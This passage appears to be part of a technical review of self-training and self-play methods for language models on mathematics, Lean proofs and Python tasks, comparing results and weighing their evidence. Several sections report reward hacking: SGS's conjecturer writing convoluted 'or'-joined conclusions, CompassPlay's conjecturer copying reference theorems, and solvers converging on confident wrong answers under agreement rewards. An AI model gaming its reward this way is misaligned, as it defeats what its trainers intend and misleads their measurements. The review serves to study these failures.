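To see whether self-rewarding corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing answers, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time. They compared the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token) before training and after 100 passes. On 22 problems, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. These runs used the trajectory-level entropy reward, so they are only indirect evidence about voting, though the theory predicts similar sharpening for both.

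In the two cases that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even when the greedy answer was wrong. The model already tended to be more confident when it was right, and training made its greedy answer match the highest-reward response.

This also affects the evidence for gains on unseen problems. In the experiment where training on six problems with mostly wrong answers corrected two others, direct training had already corrected the same two, so greater confidence was known to help on them. The result shows that training on one problem can change the answer to another, but two problems selected this way can't show how often the change is an improvement.

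The number of training problems mattered more than expected. He and colleagues trained on majority votes for 600 steps, using between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, even when repeated with different random seeds, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model trained on 32 problems drifted about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model memorise its answers without changing its general behaviour. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, which helps explain why TTRL's runs on small tests did not collapse.

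They then chose 32 problems on which the initial majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every voted label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. The model hadn't learned the right answers to the training problems, but it may have become less random or better at finishing its answers in the expected form. Early gains in other voting experiments could partly come from the same changes, so a rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the votes.

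### Fifteen rounds and a measure of new information

Most studies of repeated training stop after three or four rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues applied the data-processing inequality to training loops. They ran six methods for 15 rounds each, all with Qwen3-4B-Base and the MATH dataset. The table shows results for the simplest loop, based on eight answers to each of 500 test problems.

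| Round | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper dates the decline from round 9, but the model had already lost almost five points by round 8. Pass@8 also fell, so the later models had become worse on both measures, rather than more reliable but less varied.

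The paper calls this run R-Zero at one point, but its appendices describe a simplified in-house loop that compares answers with the true ones. If that description is right, wrong votes did not cause the decline. The separate R-Zero run lasted longer, peaking at 48.7% in round 9 and falling to 44.3% by round 15. The scores in these runs are well below the 68% the paper reports for the untrained model on MATH, probably because the long runs used stricter answer matching. Only changes within a run are therefore informative.

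Wang and colleagues propose a way to see the decline coming without an answer key. After each round, they fine-tune a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how poorly it predicts the next round's text:

information gain = prediction cost of the new round − prediction cost of the previous round

The cost is the average negative log-probability per token. If the new round contains unfamiliar material, the small model predicts it badly and the gain is positive. If the new round resembles the old one, the gain is close to zero. When the small model fits the previous round perfectly, and leaving aside the adjustment for length, the gain equals

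KL(new ‖ previous) + entropy of new − entropy of previous

so it combines how far the data have moved with how much more varied they have become.

Suppose the previous round had two kinds of problem in a ratio of 20 to 80, and the new round has them in equal shares. The gain is 0.6 bits. If the next round then shifts to 90 to 10, the KL term (+0.53 bits) and the change in entropy (−0.53 bits) cancel exactly, so the gain is zero even though the data have changed greatly and lost most of their variety. The measure can also be high for nonsense, which is hard to predict, because it detects unfamiliar text whether or not that text is correct or worth learning.

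In practice, the gain gave a useful warning. In all six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues then tested a rule that stops a run once the gain has stayed that low for two rounds in a row:

| Which model to keep | R-Zero | Average of six methods |
|---|---|---|
| The last one (round 15) | 44.3% | 39.0% |
| The one chosen by information gain | 47.9% | 46.3% |
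| The one chosen by accuracy on held-out problems | 48.6% | 47.0% |
| The best in hindsight | 48.7% | 47.2% |

The rule avoided most of the loss. Using a small set of problems with known answers worked slightly better, but the measure doesn't need answers. The warning also came one round before the peak in single runs with a Llama model and with programming problems. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

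Every run declined, so these tests don't establish that the measure distinguishes a loop that is about to decline from one that will keep improving. Any quantity that shrank steadily over the early rounds would also have served as a warning before the peak. A stronger test would check whether the measure stays high in a loop that continues to improve. Wang and colleagues come closest to this by adding outside problems after the stopping point. The average mathematics score then rose from 53.6 to 55.7, so the model could still learn from new material when its own had run out.

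### What a peak says about the limit

A peak means that later generations did worse than an earlier one under the settings of that run, not that the model had reached the limit of its ability. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on DAPO, the votes limited the model: when the same starting model was trained on the same problems with true answers, it kept improving after training on votes had peaked.

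The number of rounds before the peak is hard to interpret on its own. Huang and colleagues used only 15 solver updates per round, so their 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 45 updates, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000 updates. R-Zero with the same base model peaked in round 3 in the original experiment and in round 9 in Wang and colleagues' version. The peak therefore depends on the implementation and the test as well as the method.

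Small differences near the peak may also be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues repeated their main training runs five times, average mathematics scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. If the original R-Zero runs varied as much, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.4 points from round 1 to round 2 could easily be noise. The fall of 2.6 points in round 4 is much less likely to be noise.

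Even a loop that shows no peak may stop improving. In He and colleagues' stable run on 32 problems, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, which left almost no training signal for GRPO.

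## Repeated training with proof checkers and program execution

Unlike a vote, a sound checker never rewards a popular wrong answer. But repeated training can still run out of material once the model has learned from every problem it can sometimes solve. Early experiments reached this point after between a couple and a few dozen rounds, and later ones have tried to get past it by having a model write new problems.

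### Keeping the answers that pass

The simplest loop samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones, fine-tunes the model on the rest, then repeats. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning on thousands of other questions, and kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer. In each round they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the latest collection, so improvements carried over between generations only through the training data.

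After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of addition problems right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained to answer without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds.

The loop stops improving when the model solves no new training problems. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32% in a single round, and the final CommonsenseQA score rose to 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times larger. On GSM8K, ten further rounds with hints added only 0.6 points.

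Checking answers against an answer key doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest, 52% of its answers pass, and nearly a quarter of those are lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied answers made the trained model worse, because more answers were correct despite bad reasoning.

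A proof checker avoids this problem because it verifies every step. The most common one in this research is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) applied expert iteration, which alternates between finding proofs and training on them, to GPT-f, a language model that writes Lean proofs. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than search alone. Goedel-Prover later used a sequence of provers. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), each one learned from the proofs its predecessors had found and then attempted new problems.

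In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop on larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family, using competition mathematics and programming problems. Their method, ReST-EM, multiplies the probability of each answer by its reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An exact update would therefore raise the solve rate on a training problem from, say, 2% to 100% in one round. Real updates fall short because they use a limited number of samples and the model fits them imperfectly.

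In theory, ideal ReST-EM updates never lower a certain bound on training performance, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new problems. Gains on test problems shrank after a couple of rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the training sets had only 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Pass@k and majority-vote accuracy also rose, so the model had not simply become more consistent.

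### When new proofs become rare

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days for expert iteration on LeanWorkbook, a large collection of mathematics problems translated into Lean, and proved 13.2% of the statements. Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that 98.5% of this computation produced no proof.

Dong and Ma measured the shortage in an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker. Once their model had proved 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, it made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements. Only 131 attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Fine-tuning on so few new proofs had almost no effect.

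Their solution, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), has one model act as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer is given a theorem the prover has already proved and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved statement, and trains on the proofs that the proof checker accepts. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover proved at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. Chen and Li model this kind of system as a walk through a graph of theorems.

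STP drops the fifth of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement, because a statement can be hard to prove simply by being convoluted. It also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, to keep the conjecturer from concentrating on a few topics. At the stage where expert iteration found 131 proofs, the prover could prove at least 47% of the conjectures.

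After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem, as written in ordinary language, lacked an assumption. They estimate that even a perfect prover would prove only between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset.

The model also improved on theorems outside its training set. The table shows the share of problems it proved within a given number of attempts on miniF2F (high-school level) and ProofNet (college level). The third row leaves out the validation problems that accompany these two tests.

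| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 | ProofNet, 128 | ProofNet, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP on LeanWorkbook only | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP with validation problems | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

On miniF2F, the trained model proved more theorems with 128 attempts than the starting model did with 3,200, so training did more than help the model find, in fewer attempts, proofs that the starting model would have found within 3,200. The gain on ProofNet was not that large.

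STP did not always train each model from the previous one. Later models learned from a limited store of recent proofs and could forget earlier skills, so Dong and Ma periodically retrained the starting model on all the correct proofs so far. They produced the final model the same way. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists further weaknesses, including unstable training and conjectures that cluster around certain topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

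### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without the collection of human problems that STP still needs. A single model writes short Python programs with inputs, and a Python interpreter runs them to find the outputs. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The interpreter checks its answers. In R-Zero, the voted labels became less accurate as the questions got harder, but the interpreter can compute a correct label however hard the program is to follow.

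The proposer's reward is

1 − solve rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

so a task that the solver gets right in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. R-Zero's reward is highest at one half. Absolute Zero instead favours tasks that are only just within reach.

The loop began with one trivial program that returns its input. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the loop trained it only on code. The average gain was 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 13.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one. On tasks like those in training, the 3-billion-parameter version levelled off at around 200 steps, while the two larger versions kept improving.

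Some of this improvement may reflect ability that the models already had. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 20.2% on mathematics and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.9%, which suggests that the initial scores understate what the larger model could do. All the scores are based on one answer per problem, so they don't show whether training taught the models new skills or made them more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

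Zhao and colleagues' best model also beat by 1.8 points the previous best model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected mathematics problems. But the two had different starting models. When both methods started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, training on the human-selected problems gave an average score of 48.6%, slightly above the 46.8% from Absolute Zero, in which the model writes its own tasks.

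Rewarding the proposer made little difference. With the general-purpose model, training only the solver raised the average from 39.8% to 45.4%, and training both roles raised it to 46.8%. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the programming model, using three runs with the proposer's reward and one without. With the reward, coding accuracy was 56.9% rather than 55.0%, and mathematics accuracy was 47.7% rather than 48.0%. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice on correctly labelled tasks, which the model could write without a reward for writing them well.

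### Self-Guided Self-Play

These runs were too short to show whether the proposer would eventually limit progress. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for about 200 rounds on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems, from school to undergraduate mathematics. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has a solver, a conjecturer that proposes problems and a guide that judges them. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. The guide stays frozen while the other two train separately.

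Each round has four steps:

1. For every target problem that the solver has never proved, the conjecturer writes one related problem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it proved in more than half its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

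The conjecturer's reward, before rescaling within each round, is

reward = (1 − solve rate) × guide score

The first factor becomes zero if the solver never proved the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide rates each problem for relevance to its target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

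with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The difficulty factor is 0.75 and the guide score is 6, so the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A convoluted problem that the solver proves only once has a higher difficulty factor, 0.875, but its reward is 0 if the guide rates its complexity at 3.

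The guide is an AI judge, but it affects only which problems the solver practices on. If the guide makes a mistake, the solver may work on a useless problem, but Lean still rejects every invalid proof.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could in four attempts per target. It passed the larger model after 6.3 million generated answers. Bailey and colleagues also compared SGS with their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained the solver the same way but without new problems. They fitted curves to the results and estimate that SGS would eventually level off at a solve rate 7% higher. SGS passed the ordinary method's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds.

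### Testing the headline result

The comparison with the larger model doesn't show that the small one became a better prover. Over 200 rounds, the small model made 1,600 attempts at each target, while the larger model made four, and a single success counted. If both had a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the small model would have an 80% chance of proving it at least once and the larger one a 0.4% chance. A fairer test would give the final small model and the larger one the same number of attempts at theorems that neither had trained on.

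The targets were also the training problems. That is less of a flaw here than in an ordinary exam, because the training set had no proofs and the solver had to find every one. But results on these targets don't show how well the solver would do on other theorems. STP's results on miniF2F are better evidence of that.

Bailey and colleagues also sampled repeatedly from the unchanged starting model, and SGS outperformed both this and ordinary reinforcement learning. Training therefore improved the result beyond what extra attempts alone can explain, but these comparisons don't show how a larger model would have done with 1,600 attempts.

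SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning, the baseline, never solved. The baseline scores zero on this set by definition, though, and a second baseline run would probably have solved a few of these targets by luck. SGS had also generated 8 million answers by then, compared with 4 million for the baseline.

SGS's observed lead over the baseline was at most about 4 percentage points, with twice as many generated answers. The baseline solved the other 1,977 targets, or 59.5% of the total. Even if SGS solved all of those too, adding 10% of the remaining 1,346 would bring it to only about 63.5%. The larger difference in final solve rates depends on extrapolation.

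The fitted curve has the form

solve rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the number of generated answers, R₀ is the initial solve rate and A is the limit. C_mid is the point at which the curve has covered half the distance to A, and B sets how quickly it gets there. Late in training, the distance still to go shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C^B. If B is 1, doubling the number of answers halves that distance. If B is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.

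A curve of this form always levels off, so fitting one can't test whether a limit exists. Bailey and colleagues checked how stable their estimate of A was by refitting the curve to random halves of the data, which gave a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about differences smaller than that. This check doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training run.

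Other models helped prepare the experiment. Two existing provers removed easy problems, one of them also removed statements it could prove false, and GPT-5 mini removed others it considered unprovable. This filtering applied equally to every model in the comparison. The help with the guide matters more to whether the model guided itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B followed the guide's required format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 reviews by GPT-4.1 mini. This raised the rate above 99%, but it may also have taught the guide some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement. The researchers also refined the guide's instructions by hand after inspecting flawed problems from a long trial run.

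### Which parts of the loop matter

Bailey and colleagues reran the experiment with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer, no guide | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than a trained conjecturer without a guide |
| Conjecturer not shown the unsolved targets, no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
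| Full SGS with a different update rule for the solver (CISPO) | About the same limit as CISPO alone |

Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target mattered more than any other choice about its design. Without a target, it wrote plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but training on them didn't help the solver prove more targets. A reward based only on the solve rate can't distinguish a problem that helps with the target from an unrelated one that is equally hard.

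The guide's effect on the estimated limit was only 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit, but its effect on the problems was much clearer. Without the guide, the conjecturer eventually wrote conclusions almost ten times as long as those of the targets, and more than 80% of its conclusions joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% for the targets. This version produced far more usable practice problems than full SGS but solved fewer targets. Although Lean checked every proof, the conjecturer had learned to raise its reward without writing more useful problems, which is a form of reward hacking.

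Freezing the conjecturer prevented this, but as the solver improved, fewer of the fixed conjecturer's problems were hard enough to train on. The loop gradually approached ordinary reinforcement learning on the original targets.

The solver's update rule mattered because the conjecturer depends on variety in the solver's attempts. CISPO, a method related to GRPO, caused rapid entropy collapse, so the solver gave nearly the same answer each time. If all eight attempts at a problem are the same, they all pass or all fail, and the conjecturer gets no reward either way. Bailey and colleagues chose to train the solver only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half. With that rule and a supply of new problems, variety stayed stable.

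In the last 300 targets that SGS solved, as the solver got closer to proving a target, it more often proved the easier problems that the conjecturer had written for that target. This is consistent with the easier problems serving as stepping stones, but a solver that was improving for any other reason would also start proving the easier problems first.

### Comparisons with STP, AlphaProof and CompassPlay

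When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on the same 3,323 problems, SGS overtook it after about a million generated answers. STP's conjecturer starts from theorems the prover has already proved, while SGS's starts from unsolved targets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this difference, because STP also trains its prover by expert iteration, which did slightly worse than SGS's update rule even when neither method had new problems.

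When AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, trains on a hard problem at test time, a frozen version of Google's Gemini supplies the related problems. SGS did better with a trained conjecturer than with a frozen one, but AlphaProof might not benefit from the same change. The frozen conjecturer in SGS was a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in writing proofs, and Gemini can probably write a much wider range of problems before a solver exhausts them.

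*CompassPlay* adapted the SGS loop to try to reward useful problems more directly. Its reward compares two gradients, which are the changes to the solver's weights that would make particular proofs more likely. One gradient comes from the solver's proofs of a new problem, and the other from its proof of a reference theorem. The reward is high when the two point in the same direction, because practising on the new problem should then also help the solver prove the reference theorem.

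In the Lean experiments, however, the conjecturer had access to the reference theorem, and copying it was the easiest way to match its gradient. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for the reward were near-copies. A check at round 39 had found that 77.5% were the same theorem with different names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut near-copies to below 0.5%.

After 150 rounds, the corrected version had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 target problems, while a version that rewarded only difficulty had solved 2,010. Each version was run only once, so a difference of 21 problems could easily be chance. The corrected version reached 2,010 in only 93 rounds, which saved 40% of the computing time. But that figure comes from the same two runs, and when both versions are solving few new problems per round, even a small lead in solved problems becomes a large lead in rounds.

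## Experiments on why self-play stalls or collapses

A self-play loop can use an external checker to grade the solver's answers and to decide which of the proposer's tasks the solver trains on. Absolute Zero used the Python interpreter for both, so its results don't show which use matters more. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. When the interpreter filtered the tasks, the model learned to predict what Python programs do even if the reward came from agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, the model collapsed even when the interpreter supplied the reward.

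### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for up to 700 steps. The same model played both roles. As proposer it wrote a Python function and an input, and as solver it predicted the output. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

- Task filter: with the filter on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any readable task enters.
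- Solver's reward: an answer earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output, or it earns the share of the 16 sampled answers that agree with it. Under the agreement reward, an answer that 12 of the 16 attempts give earns 0.75.
- Proposer's reward: a task earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy on it. The reference answer is either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

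They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators and two integer variables, where every valid expression has exactly one value. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | about 14% | about 53% |
| On | True answers | True answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True answers | 67% | 63% |
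| On | Agreement | Own claims | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True answers | True answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True answers | Own claims | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True answers | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claims | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, every filtered run improved, while every unfiltered run's score fell to almost zero. Filtered runs also improved at two related tasks, working out a program's input and writing code, while unfiltered runs got worse at both. The gains in the toy language are less certain. That test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and part of the rise from 53% to 60% could be chance. The falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance.

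### False consensus and ambiguous tasks

With the agreement reward, the solver can learn to give the same wrong answer every time, as happened in the voting runs that collapsed. In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap between the solver's average reward and its true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps, which means it received nearly the full reward for answers that were nearly always wrong.

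When the interpreter grades the answers, agreement alone earns no reward, but the tasks can still be flawed. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an ordering that Python randomises between runs. The interpreter's recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so a sensible prediction may earn no reward. The proposer's reward may have encouraged such programs, because it is highest for tasks that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for those tasks.

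The toy language has no ambiguous programs, so it helps separate failures that depend on ambiguity from those that don't. Without the filter, runs graded on true answers stayed close to their starting accuracy, while runs graded on agreement still fell. So false consensus can occur without ambiguous tasks, but collapse under true grading apparently requires them. This narrows the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter, because true grading alone prevented collapse in the toy language, though the solver learned little.

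Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which the unfiltered solver with the agreement reward collapsed in fewer steps on Python when the proposer's reward used true answers. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, more uniform programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The true answers affect only the choice of tasks, so the solver gets no correction from them.

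The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one pair of Python runs that ended at almost the same accuracy. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's argument that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which implies that cleaner programs should slow the collapse.

### Loosening the filter

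Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a set fraction of the tasks that failed it. Neither role's reward used true answers in these runs. Admitting 5% of the failing tasks raised the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but it was 0.4% with 40% admitted.

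A broader average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse. At the 40% leak rate, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

The leak rate is the share of failing tasks that get past the filter, so the share of bad tasks in the training pool also depends on how many of the proposer's tasks fail. At a 40% leak rate, bad tasks make up 29% of the pool if half of the proposer's tasks fail, and 78% if 90% fail. A proposer that drifts towards failing tasks therefore lowers the quality of the pool even when the leak rate stays the same. Pu and colleagues think this feedback explains why their loop collapsed while J was still 0.6. J comes from Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy checkers, which predicts learning whenever J is positive. But the comparison is loose, because in that theory J describes a checker that grades answers, and this filter only admits tasks.

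Another run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then a 5% leak. It matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. This is puzzling because the same leak from the first step had lowered accuracy by less than a point. Pu and colleagues report one result for each setting, so variation between runs could explain the difference.

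The strict filter prevented collapse but not a stall. In the run with true answers in both rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all. In the strict run without true answers, fewer than 1% of the tasks proposed late in training entered the pool. Loosening the filter didn't raise that share until training had collapsed, so new tasks seem to have become scarce because the proposer was running out of ones at the right difficulty.

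A filter can even halt a self-play loop. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing and reports results for only two rounds. In an exploratory third round with Llama 3.1 8B, the filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs because the model's answers had become too short.

### Does the checker do the work?

With the filter on, the agreement reward raised Python accuracy by 53 points, and a reward based on true answers raised it by 57. This suggests the interpreter helped mainly by filtering the tasks. In the run where both roles relied on the model's own answers, it removed questions that had no single correct output but never gave the solver a correct output. Agreement should be a more reliable sign of correctness on the remaining questions.

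But a filter on tasks can't correct a popular wrong answer to a valid question. The voting experiments on DAPO used competition problems that were written by people and had definite answers, so an ideal filter would have admitted nearly all of them. Training on votes still collapsed, in some runs only after several hundred steps. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps with only eight solver tasks per step, which may be too little training to show whether the filter prevents false consensus or just delays it.

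As with Absolute Zero, the low starting score may understate what the model could already do. The paper doesn't compare the trained solver with the starting model's majority vote or repeated attempts, so sharpening could explain much of the rise.

Another useful comparison would be with a filter that discards the same number of tasks at random. Guo, Wu and Yiu made a similar comparison without reinforcement learning in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations and measured compositionality, which is how far the meaning of an expression follows from its parts. Compositionality rose and then fell without a filter. Filtering by task success sustained it, but random filtering did not. This supports the view that what the filter selects matters, not just how much it removes.

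An interpreter also can't check whether a program matches its description. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n", then ran self-play in which the model wrote both the description and the program. In every task they audited, the program's output contained the same mistake. After training on those outputs, the model answered no more than 3% of the relevant test questions correctly.

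They then had the original model, which didn't make the same mistake, write a second program from each description to supply the answers. Accuracy rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. Two of these runs differed only in random seed but finished at 28% and 58%, which is a reason to be cautious about single runs of similar loops.

### Invalid questions

An interpreter cannot reject a badly posed mathematics question written in ordinary language. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they made sense. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

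R-Zero's own filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree. In round five, only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Like the proposer's reward, the filter can't separate contradictory questions from suitably hard ones.

To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 46.5 with the invalid questions and to 49.9 with the repaired ones.

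Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, then uses the solver's judgements to filter tasks and penalise the proposer. A frozen copy of the starting model also compares pairs of questions to catch repeats. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten, well below its starting score. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9, in round ten, so improvement lasted at least seven rounds longer. Most of those extra rounds added little, though, as R-Quest had already passed R-Zero's peak after one round and reached 51.6 within five.

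R-Quest relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the questions that taught its solver to recognise invalid ones, and each later round mixes in a small share of these questions. R-Quest still supports Pu and colleagues' main point in a setting without an interpreter, because both it and R-Zero reward the solver for matching its own majority vote. By round ten, the vote was right on 54.7% of R-Quest's valid questions and 2.1% of R-Zero's.

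*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) builds a similar check into the reward. The proposer must supply a reference answer with each problem, and it receives no reward for difficulty unless a verifier accepts both the problem and the answer.

### Repeated skills

A valid question may still teach the model nothing new. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes R-Zero's decline to questions that look different but exercise the same skills. R-Zero penalises only similar wording, and only within the current batch, so the proposer can repeat problems from earlier rounds without penalty, or turn a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits into one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

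R-Diverse stores questions from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. To measure resemblance, it has a programming model write a short Python solution to each question and compares the solutions instead of the wording. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, to limit forgetting. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

| R-Diverse | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
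|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, seven benchmarks | 42.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| 4 billion, without AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| 8 billion, seven benchmarks | 49.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

In the same paper, R-Zero with the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 42.9 by round five. R-Diverse was still improving when the experiment ended, so it extended the improvement by at least two rounds. But the smaller model's steady rise with R-Diverse depends partly on AIME 2025, a benchmark with only 30 problems. In round four, its score on AIME 2025 jumped from 6.3% to 16.0%, while its average on the other six benchmarks fell. The larger model improved in every round, whether or not AIME 2025 is included.

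R-Diverse's questions became less repetitive over time. GPT-4o judged 59% of them to be repeats of earlier ones at first and 53% later, while the share for R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier rounds lowered the final average by 3.0 points, and removing its comparison of solutions lowered it by 2.1.

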